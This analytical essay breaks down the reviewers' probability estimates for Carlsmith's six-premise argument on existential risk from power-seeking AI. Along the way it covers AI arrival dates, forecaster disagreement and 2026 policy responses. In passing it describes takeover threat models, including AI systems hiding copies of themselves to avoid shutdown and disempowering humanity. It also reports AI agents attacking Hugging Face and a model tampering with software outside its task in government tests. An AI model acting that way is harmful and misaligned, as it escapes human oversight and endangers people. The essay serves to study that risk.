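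These incidents fell far below premise 4's damage threshold. In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn (The Next Web, 2026). If the attack had wiped out all of that value, the loss would have been about 1.3% of the threshold. The actual loss was presumably a small fraction of that, since Nvidia still wanted to buy the company.

The United States government responded mainly with a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* by the Associated Press (2026). In the same week, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that Trump did not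 intend to hold the industry back.

The United States also agreed with China to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). This is modest evidence against Carlsmith's pessimism about international coordination. The channel may help the two governments avoid mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other side, but it doesn't commit either of them to shut anything down.

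Binding rules were mostly in preparation before the attack. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most advanced models, will apply from January 2027, but Mondaq (2026) had already described it as final in April, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies also began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI was a direct response to the attack, but it is not a binding rule (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). In the European Union, a law that came into force two weeks after the attack postponed some duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and others to August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

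Few legislatures could have written a serious law in the less than three months between the attack and the start of October. Even so, this record is evidence against the hope that small incidents will quickly produce binding limits. Companies made larger changes than governments did, by pausing some of their training.

It is weaker evidence about Aschenbrenner's view, because he predicted extraordinary measures only after something really frightening. He pointed to governments' caution about new technology during the Covid pandemic. American regulators suspended a vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately exposed volunteers to the virus, although he thought such trials could have brought vaccines six months sooner. Carlsmith grants that people are often cautious about new technology, but cites research that makes viruses more dangerous as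 a counterexample. In the vaccine cases, regulators already had the authority to say no, but nobody in the United States yet has similar authority over the training of AI models, so public caution may have less effect.

### When people can't or won't correct a system

Correction might also succeed only in part. Carlsmith describes a system that has hidden so many copies of itself that people could remove them only by shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. Another system might control weapons that make further conflict too destructive. People might then reach an agreement with the system, or confine it to part of the world or the economy, and share power without losing all of it.

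Premise 5 would be false in that case for as long as the arrangement held. Carlsmith doubts that it would hold for long. A system with long-term goals that had already taken power against people's wishes would still have reasons to seek more, and it would be in a better position to get it. Giving premise 5 a low probability because one expects a compromise therefore depends on the compromise lasting, since people could still be permanently disempowered years later.

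### Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith says he hadn't thought about premise 6 very much when he gave it a 95% probability. The premise depends on what the AI systems would do with the future and how good that would be.

Aschenbrenner gives the premise 50%, for two reasons. First, he thinks people would fight hard to stop an AI with terrible aims but would care much less about one that was only slightly off, so the systems that end up in charge would mostly be of the milder kind. Second, he isn't sure such a system would do worse than present-day society. He gives the example of an AI that maximises economic output, properly understood, but neglects the opera, and compares this to a victory for a political party he dislikes.

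Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose half of all misaligned systems have terrible aims and half have mildly wrong ones, and people stop 20% of the mild ones. If they also stop 90% of the terrible ones, only about 11% of the systems that get through are terrible:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.11.$$

If they stop only 30% of the terrible ones, the figure is about 47%. The effect depends almost entirely on how good people are at stopping an AI they want to stop. Carlsmith thinks that if the first five premises came true, most people would have wanted to prevent what was happening but been unable to. This part of the disagreement about premise 6 therefore repeats the disagreement about premise 5. Aschenbrenner also left most of the mild cases out of his 20% for premise 5, and he says that including them would have put his estimate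 for premise 6 below 50%.

Carlsmith also doubts that slightly wrong aims would make the future only slightly worse. Economic output and human welfare go together today, but an AI that pushed output as far as it could might break that connection, just as the boat-racing AI broke the connection between scoring points and progressing round the course. He expects the systems to have goals unrelated to what people care about, rather than evil ones.

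Aschenbrenner's second reason is that an AI might develop good values. Evolution is a crude process, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he sees no reason why training an AI couldn't do the same. A more intelligent system might even understand what is right better than people do. He therefore halves the probability of catastrophe.

Carlsmith rejects this. If someone programs an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, and it won't come to see that winning is the proper aim. He also believes that the values people have reason to pursue depend on what humans in particular happen to care about. If so, there is no common answer for all intelligent minds to discover. Better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because someone who believes in objective moral truths, and thinks that understanding them is enough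 to motivate a mind, will find Aschenbrenner's position much more plausible.

The superforecasters' answers show the same divide. Of the 21 who first answered alone, nine gave premise 6 at least 95%, eight gave it 20% or less, and four were in between. The median was 76.5% and fell to 40% after the discussion, but neither figure reflects what most of them thought. Carlsmith says he is less inclined to defer to them here than elsewhere because the question is largely ethical. A good record of predicting elections doesn't make someone a better judge of how much a future without human control would be worth, and no later event will show who was right.

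The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who gave the premise 80%, found it plausible that in some of these scenarios humans should have given the AI systems power but refused to. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously because he thinks some AI systems may deserve moral consideration and may eventually have a just claim to political rights. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule over whatever they build, and he accepts that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right. But he wants people to make that choice deliberately, once they understand it, and in the scenario premise 5 describes, they never get to make it.

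## How the expected date of advanced AI changes the other premises

Premise 1 is that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070. Carlsmith multiplies its probability by those of the other five premises, so halving it halves the result. The dates behind that probability also affect the later premises, because systems that arrive in 2028 will enter a very different world from systems that arrive in 2065. Carlsmith invites readers who disagree with his 65% to substitute their own number. But a reader who changes only that number still relies on Carlsmith's other five estimates, which he made with his own dates in mind.

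### What the 65% assumed

Carlsmith spent little time on this forecast and relied partly on research by his colleagues. Ajeya Cotra's model, which extrapolates from trends in machine learning and uses the human brain as a reference point, put the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 above 65%. In April 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median date of 2038 for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI experts gave inconsistent answers in 2017. Depending on the wording, their median probability was above 30% or above 50% that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but 3% or 10% that all labour would be automated by then. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought a figure under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

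None of this shows how Carlsmith spread the 65% over the years, but Cotra's estimates are a rough guide. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her best guess as 18% by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If Carlsmith's dates were similar, APS systems would arrive by 2036 in only about 28% of the cases where premise 1 comes true (0.18 ÷ 0.65). His credences for the later premises would then mostly describe a world that had at least fifteen years to prepare. When he explains his 40% for premise 3, he says that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment.

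Kokotajlo gave premise 1 a probability of 77%, not far above Carlsmith's, but his median date was 2030. If that median refers to APS systems, they arrive by 2030 in about 65% of the cases where premise 1 holds. His estimates for premises 3 to 5 therefore apply to mostly different decades than Carlsmith's, which may explain some of the gap between them.

An invented example shows how much the dates can matter. Suppose a reader gives 40% to APS systems arriving by 2035 and 30% to their arriving between 2035 and 2070. She thinks the other five premises have a 15% chance of all being true if the systems arrive early, and a 6% chance if they arrive late. Her total is

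$$0.40 \times 0.15 + 0.30 \times 0.06 = 7.8\%.$$

Progress then speeds up, and she moves the split to 60% and 10%. Premise 1 is still at 70%, but the total is now

$$0.60 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.06 = 9.6\%.$$

The product of her last five credences has risen from about 11% to about 14%, although she hasn't changed her mind about what would happen in either period. If she had thought early arrival was safer and swapped the 15% and the 6%, the same news would have lowered her total from 6.9% to 5.1%.

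### Why early arrival could be worse, or better

Most obviously, early arrival gives researchers less time to learn how to align the systems. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares the work, in person-years, with past engineering projects. It estimates that making AI safe will take more effort than making steam engines safe but probably less than the Apollo programme, and that researchers are perhaps 10–20% of the way there. Suppose they have done 15% of the work, and the total effort they have ever put in doubles every two years. They would finish in about five and a half years. If APS systems arrived in three years, researchers would have done only about 42% of the work. If the systems arrived in 2055, the work would already be finished, so a further delay to 2065 would hardly matter. Real research is less predictable, but the calculation shows why a delay of a few years could matter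 much more now than later.

Research is also more useful in some years than in others. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the institute that Soares led, concedes that a pause in AI progress might once have left alignment researchers looking in the wrong place, with no way to test their ideas, but argues that the world is different now. A late date therefore helps most if researchers have capable systems to study in the meantime.

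If APS systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble today's language models, so what people have learned about those models would still apply. Carlsmith mentions this as one way the date matters. How reassuring the resemblance is depends on how well current alignment techniques work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article's own view is that some of the biggest problems are far from solved, and the attack on Hugging Face is a reason to agree. Still, anyone who shares Dalrymple's optimism about current models has a reason to prefer that APS systems arrive soon rather than later and through an unfamiliar technique.

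The date also partly reflects how people behave. If APS systems arrive very soon, that will probably be because companies spent heavily and seldom paused, and companies in such a hurry are more likely to deploy something dangerous. Late arrival is harder to interpret. Governments might have agreed to slow down, in which case they would also be better prepared to correct failures. Or research might have stalled, which would not be evidence of whether governments can cooperate.

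If advanced AI arrives early, however, fewer developers might be involved, which would mean fewer chances for one of them to be careless. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies that each run a million copies of their few smartest AIs, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. Five companies could agree on precautions more easily than fifty, but a fault in one of the minds would be present in every copy of it.

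Aschenbrenner, who gave premise 1 a probability of only 25%, thought dates mattered for both alignment and correction. In the review that Open Philanthropy published, he says strategic awareness seems much harder to achieve than human-level language ability, so he expects people to have other very capable AI for a long time before they have APS systems. They could use it to help with alignment, for example by consulting a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Carlsmith agrees that this would help a lot, if people could make such a system truthful and keep it from developing its own long-term goals.

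Aschenbrenner's argument depends more on the time between the development of the two kinds of system than on the date when they arrive. If researchers made no progress until 2059 and then developed both kinds within a year, people would have no experience with the safer kind, despite the late date. A gap of ten years would be useful whenever it began.

Institutions also need time, and systems built in 2027 would arrive before some of the European Union's postponed duties applied. But the world of 2027 would also be harder for an AI to take over than the world of a later date. Carlsmith notes that people may have automated much more of the world's infrastructure by the time they build APS systems. A system that arrived early would depend on human labour for longer, which is a reason to assign premise 5 a lower probability.

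Premises 2 and 6 seem less sensitive to the date. Companies are already building AI agents, so if APS systems arrive soon, there will almost certainly be incentives to build them. A long delay might give people time to automate the same work with specialised tools that don't plan. On premise 6, Garfinkel's answers published by Open Philanthropy describe an AI that acts as if it cares about human welfare but refuses to give up power, like a benign dictator. He says that if people's values are likely to get worse over time, the present generation might do better to create such a system by accident than to leave the future to its descendants. If so, a takeover might be less bad if it happened sooner. The argument relies on a pessimistic assumption about human values and a very well-behaved dictator, so it shouldn't change estimates of premise 6 much.

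### The effect of the 2070 deadline

Some of the difference between early and late arrival has nothing to do with how dangerous the systems are. Every premise has the same deadline, so systems that arrive in 2069 have a year in which to disempower humanity, and systems that arrive in 2030 have forty. Suppose that once APS systems exist, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% a year. The chance of catastrophe by 2070 is then

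$$1 - 0.995^{40} \approx 18\%$$

if they arrive in 2030, but only about 5% if they arrive in 2060. The yearly danger is the same in both cases. A reader who expects late arrival could therefore report a low total while thinking that the same catastrophe will probably happen in the 2080s. Carlsmith says that his own figures would rise with a later deadline.

The superforecasters' answers may show this effect. They gave about 1% to an existential catastrophe by 2070 from the six-premise scenario. Asked separately to assume that AGI exists by 2070, they gave 6% to an existential catastrophe by 2200 from AGI that people had lost control of. Because the second question assumes AGI and doesn't require the six premises, the extra 130 years can't explain the whole difference. Premise 1 can't explain it either, since they gave it 80%, and dividing 1% by 0.8 gives only 1.25%.

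### Removing premise 1 from the totals

The reviewers' credences in premise 1 ran from Wallace's 10% to more than 99% from an anonymous computer scientist. Dividing each reviewer's total by their figure for premise 1 gives a rough idea of how worried they would be if they knew that APS systems were coming:

| Forecaster | Premise 1 | All six premises | Last five, given premise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
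| Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 44% | 57% |

Wallace didn't give a number for premise 6, so his row uses 100%. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was 65%, well above the 44% from multiplying his answers. He explains in a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that his real view is more pessimistic than the product because he distrusts multiplying so many stages.

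Wallace's total is low mostly because he expects slow progress. Assuming APS systems are possible, he is about twice as worried as Carlsmith, even though he thinks that learning to build them will also teach people a lot about their goals. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner are still much less worried than Carlsmith on the same assumption. Citing all three as sceptics obscures this difference, because Wallace's low total is reassuring only to readers who also expect slow progress.

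But the division only removes premise 1 as a multiplier. Wallace's 17% covers arrival at any time before 2070, and since he gives the whole period only a 10% chance, he presumably places most of that 10% near its end. He might give a higher figure for arrival in 2028, because researchers would have had less time and the systems would have more years left before 2070. Early arrival would also surprise him and might make him doubt his other assumptions, such as the link between building these systems and understanding them.

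Aschenbrenner did a similar calculation in the opposite direction. He reported a total of about 0.5% with his own dates and about 1.3% with Carlsmith's, which is what he would get by raising premise 1 from 25% to 65% and leaving the other premises unchanged. But he had written that his longer timelines were an important part of his optimism about alignment, so he should also have raised at least premise 3 when he adopted Carlsmith's dates. The 1.3% is therefore probably too low.

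Aschenbrenner later changed his mind about the dates, and in June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI is close. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) disputes the assumptions behind the essay's forecast of AGI by 2027. Raising Aschenbrenner's premise 1 from 25% to 95% and keeping his other figures from 2021 gives about 2%. That figure can't be attributed to him, because it combines his new dates with an optimism that depended on the old ones.

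Premise 1 alone can't explain the increase in Carlsmith's own estimate. If his other five credences stayed the same, certainty about premise 1 would raise his total only to 7.9%, but by May 2022 his estimate was above 10%. Unless he had greatly increased his allowance for scenarios outside the six premises, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise. Earlier expected dates could be a reason.

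Kokotajlo's median has moved both earlier and later. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and its scenario *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving by the end of the decade. His median for superintelligence was 2027 when the scenario came out and 2029 by the time of the 80,000 Hours interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. According to a recollection in MIRI's commentary, he said he would be much less pessimistic if superintelligence came after 2030 than before it. If so, he thinks the date affects the later premises, and a delay of a few years could lower his total probability of catastrophe even if his probability for premise 1 stayed the same.

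### Whether current systems meet the definition

Premise 1 requires a single kind of system with all three APS properties, at an affordable price. The standard for advanced capability doesn't rise as the world changes. In his replies to Garfinkel, Carlsmith says he meant tasks that would have brought considerable power in 2021, even if everyone has since strengthened their defences.

The strongest evidence that current AI meets this standard is in persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study directly compares AI with some of the best humans at a task that Carlsmith lists. However, persuading one person at a time is only part of running a political campaign.

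The evidence on hacking is alarming but less direct. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, by tampering with software the targets relied on. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the result partly reflects the model's disposition, and it doesn't show whether the best human hackers would have done better.

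The evidence is most mixed for research. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best AI score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). But solving problems that someone else has chosen is only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Agents whose conclusions always need correcting don't meet Carlsmith's definition, which requires a system to automate a task almost completely.

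There is less doubt about planning. METR (2026) estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that Claude Mythos Preview has about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Such tasks would be hard to complete without something close enough to planning for Carlsmith's purposes. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence of strategic awareness. The agents' mistake about the scorer doesn't rule out strategic awareness, since people make such mistakes too.

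Premise 1 is arguably true already if excellence at persuasion is enough, but not yet if a system has to automate something as broad as scientific research. Either way, a probability much below 90% for 2070 would be hard to defend. Wallace's 10% and Aschenbrenner's 25% were reasonable in 2021, but later developments have made them outdated.

A reader who now sets premise 1 at nearly 100% should be careful when estimating premise 5, because if GPT-6 Astra counts as an APS system, some APS systems are too weak to overpower humanity. The later premises would depend on what its successors can do by 2070 and how long people have before those successors arrive.

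### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasters who expect advanced AI soon rely heavily on the trend in METR's measurements. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) calculates that the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability doubles every 4.2 months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) use 4 to 4.5 months in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Seven doublings would take AI from 16-hour tasks to tasks of about 2,000 hours, or one working year. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, AI would reach that length in about July 2028 if the doubling time is four months, or about April 2030 if it is seven months, roughly the average for 2019 to 2025.

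This extrapolation is fragile. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and a system that fails at half of its year-long projects would still need a lot of supervision. Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of a long plateau in AI progress at 10–20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute also says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

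Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The institute's panel was asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an APS system needs to excel at only a few powerful tasks. Someone could think, without contradiction, that APS systems exist in 2026 and that AGI is 24 years away.

For the later premises, the length of that interval now matters more than the date of the first APS system. If the experts are right, people may have two decades of experience with systems that can do real harm but can't take over, much like the gap that made Aschenbrenner optimistic. If Kokotajlo is right, they have about three years, and Soares's worry that people won't have time to learn from failures becomes much more serious. In the invented example, the reader could replace early and late arrival with a short and a long interval, and her total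 would again depend on how she divided the probability between them.

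## Which premises account for the reviewers' disagreement

The published overall probabilities for the six-premise argument range from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's more than 77%, almost four million times as high. A gap between two people's estimates can come from a sharp disagreement about one premise or mild disagreements about several. Nearly everyone gave a separate probability for each premise, so we can work out which happened.

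### The two surveys

Open Philanthropy sent its invited reviewers the report and a questionnaire, which asked them to summarise the argument, comment on each stage, and assign "rough subjective probabilities to imprecisely operationalized claims". Open Philanthropy only wanted a loose sense of what each person thought, and preferred even rough probabilities to words like "plausible". Reviewers could email or call Carlsmith while they read. Twelve reviewers' reviews are public. An academic economist also wrote one but declined to publish it.

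Good Judgment's May 2023 figures are medians of everyone's latest forecast. They include superforecasters who joined during the discussion, so the group differs slightly from the original 21.

| Forecaster | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for premises 4–6 together | – | – | >77% |
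| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
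| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The median of the twelve reviewers' totals is a little under 3%. That figure deserves little weight, because Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, chose the reviewers, and twelve people are too few to represent any wider group.

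Some of the entries are also doubtful. Soares answered the three-premise version, so his 95% for premise 3 doesn't assume strong incentives. The computer scientist's figure for premise 1 could mean more than 99% or more than 0.99%, and the same reviewer may have misread premise 6. One superforecaster gave separate forecasts for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them.

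Reviewers who give clear probabilities may still be answering different questions. Garfinkel struggled to assign a probability to the argument's conclusion because he wasn't sure which outcomes count as permanent disempowerment. He asked about the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, where emulated human brains run the economy. Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether the emulations count as human and how deliberately people handed over power. He would consider it an edge case if the emulations took over through a long series of voluntary trades.

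### What makes each total low

A forecaster's total is a product, so it is hard to see at a glance how much each premise contributes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If $p_i$ is the credence in premise $i$, its share of the total is

$$s_i = \frac{-\ln p_i}{(-\ln p_1) + (-\ln p_2) + \cdots + (-\ln p_6)}.$$

Each premise's term is the negative natural logarithm of its credence, so a credence of 100% contributes nothing and each halving adds about 0.69. Carlsmith's six terms are 0.43, 0.22, 0.92, 0.43, 0.92 and 0.05, which add up to 2.97. Premises 3 and 5 each account for about 31% of that total.

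The same calculation gives very different results for other forecasters. (Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 15% | 8% | 31% | 15% | 31% | 2% |
| Wallace | 57% | 5% | 30% | 1% | 7% | – |
| Nanda | 18% | 29% | 15% | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 2% | 11% | 45% | 8% | 35% | 0% |
| Anonymous engineer | 3% | 18% | 6% | 61% | 3% | 9% |
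| Superforecasters | 4% | 2% | 9% | 22% | 49% | 15% |

Each of the first five premises is the one that at least one of these forecasters doubts most, so there is no single sceptical position on the argument. For example, Wallace and the engineer both report totals of 2%, but evidence that would greatly change Wallace's estimate might hardly change the engineer's.

These shares don't measure how low the overall probability is. Premise 3 accounts for about 35% of Kokotajlo's doubt, a larger share than for Carlsmith, although Kokotajlo is much more confident that the premise is true. His overall probability is so high that even a modest doubt about one premise makes up a large part of his total doubt. Explaining why two people disagree therefore requires comparing their credences directly.

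### Swapping one credence at a time

One way to compare Carlsmith with the superforecasters is to replace one of his six credences with theirs and see how his 5.1% estimate changes. The third column below gives the main kind of claim in each premise, though most premises contain more than one kind.

| Premise | Carlsmith → superforecasters | Main kind of claim | Effect on Carlsmith's total | New total |
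|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% → 80% | Capability | × 1.2 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 80% → 90% | Decision | × 1.1 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 40% → 58% | Disposition, and engineers' control over it | × 1.5 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 65% → 25% | Decision, with some capability and disposition | ÷ 2.6 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 40% → 5% | Capability against human resistance, and decision | ÷ 8 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 95% → 40% | Value | ÷ 2.4 | 2.2% |

Replacing Carlsmith's first three credences with the superforecasters' doubles his total to 10.3%. Replacing all six lowers it to 0.2%, about a fifth of the total that the superforecasters stated directly. Premise 5 has by far the largest effect of the six.

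The size of that effect depends on which superforecaster median we use. Using the superforecasters' earlier median of 13.5% for premise 5 would divide Carlsmith's total by three instead of eight. We can't tell how much of the later fall came from forecasters changing their minds and how much from new forecasters joining.

Swapping a credence also separates it from the assumptions behind it. The anonymous engineer is less worried than Carlsmith overall, but putting the engineer's 90% for premise 5 into Carlsmith's chain raises his total to 11.6%. The 90% is conditional on trillion-dollar failures, which Carlsmith considers much more likely than the engineer does, so the same 90% produces a much higher total in his chain.

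Lifland gives premises 1 and 6 the same probabilities as Carlsmith, so the nearly sixfold difference between their totals comes from the middle four. Using Lifland's probability for premise 5 doubles Carlsmith's total, while using his probability for premise 3 multiplies it by 1.9, premise 4 by 1.4 and premise 2 by 1.1. Thorstad's estimate is at the other extreme, but premises 3 and 5 make the most difference there too. Using his credences in those two alone would divide Carlsmith's total by 32,000.

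### The spread among all the reviewers

The same method can cover the whole group. Let $\ell_i$ be a reviewer's $-\ln p_i$ and $L$ the sum of all six. The share of the reviewers' disagreement that comes from premise $i$ is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i, L)}{\operatorname{Var}(L)},$$

where the variance measures how widely the reviewers' totals are spread, and the covariance measures how closely a premise follows those totals. A premise has a large share if the people with low totals tend to be the people who doubt it. It has a share near zero if people disagree about it in ways that have little to do with how worried they are.

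Soares and the computer scientist left too many answers blank to be included. If we also leave out Thorstad for the moment, and count Wallace's missing answer on premise 6 as 100%, nine reviewers remain. Among these nine, premise 1 accounts for 27% of the spread, premise 3 for 26%, premise 5 for 23%, premise 4 for 14%, premise 6 for 10% and premise 2 for only 1%.

The nine reviewers disagree about as much over when APS systems will arrive as over how hard they will be to align, and slightly less over whether people could stop them. Their differences over incentives explain hardly any of their overall disagreement. Nanda and Levinstein are more doubtful about incentives than Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner, but much more worried overall.

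Adding Thorstad changes the result a great deal because his total is so far from everyone else's. Premise 3 then accounts for 48% of the spread and premise 5 for 36%. In a group this small, one reviewer's 0.1% can determine which premise seems to matter most. The safest conclusion is that premises 3 and 5 are important with or without him, while premise 1 is important only when he is left out.

### Doubts about consequences

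The superforecasters give the first three premises together a 42% chance of being true, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so their low total doesn't reflect a belief that AI systems will be weak or well behaved.

The superforecasters are less pessimistic than Carlsmith about the consequences. Their lower estimates for premises 4 and 5 together divide his total by about 21, a far larger reduction than the one from their ethical disagreement over premise 6. Arguing that alignment is hard therefore addresses a premise on which they are already more pessimistic than he is. To persuade them, it would make more sense to argue about whether AI systems could overcome human resistance, or whether people would respond in time.

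But premise 5 combines both doubts, so the superforecasters' 5% can't tell us which of those two arguments to choose.

The reviewers who are more worried than Carlsmith mostly think he underestimated the same parts of the argument. Kokotajlo gives every premise a higher probability than Carlsmith does. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 30% by the route the six premises describe and about 35–40% from AI by any route. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that number is much too low.

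Some of the less worried reviewers still find certain premises more likely than Carlsmith does. Wallace puts premise 4 at 95% and premise 5 at 75%, both well above Carlsmith's figures. Thorstad and the engineer both give premise 1 a higher probability than Carlsmith does. Garfinkel comes closest to being less worried on every premise, with lower probabilities than Carlsmith's for all of them except incentives, which both put at 80%.

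### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only a little

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly after seeing the superforecasters' results. He found their written arguments unpersuasive and was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is.

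He felt he had to change his view at least slightly. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in it, lower numbers should make him less confident. How much less depends on how surprising the numbers were, and he thinks he would have expected low numbers if asked beforehand.

Carlsmith's first reason for not moving further is weaker than it looks. He himself suggests that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in weighing considerations, not in thinking of new ones, and that weights are hard to argue about in writing. If so, a superforecaster's estimate could be informative even if the review contained only familiar arguments. His doubt about long-term questions is harder to answer, because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2070.

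Forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates either. Eleven members of Lifland's forecasting team, a few of them superforecasters, gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. The five who hadn't been highly involved in it before joining the team gave 14%. That is still much higher than the figures from Good Judgment, though the later deadline explains some of the difference.

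### What discussion could and couldn't resolve

If the superforecasters hadn't thought about the arguments for long enough, more time and discussion might bring the two sides together. One participant in an earlier tournament on existential risks said their group did hardly any arguing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then organised its adversarial collaboration partly to find out whether people would agree more if they engaged properly.

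The eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking to each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with arguments made during the project.

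The institute also asked them to look for cruxes, which in this project were questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most. The best cruxes usually differed between the two groups. The concerned group's tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Economic effects and most kinds of progress in AI capabilities were poor cruxes for both groups.

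One of the strongest shared questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Another informative question was whether other participants would change their minds. Yet answering one of the top questions would be expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. People who disagree this much rarely do so because of one fact that they could look up in a few years.

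The institute identified four main sources of the disagreement, which help to explain the superforecasters' 5% for premise 5:

- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

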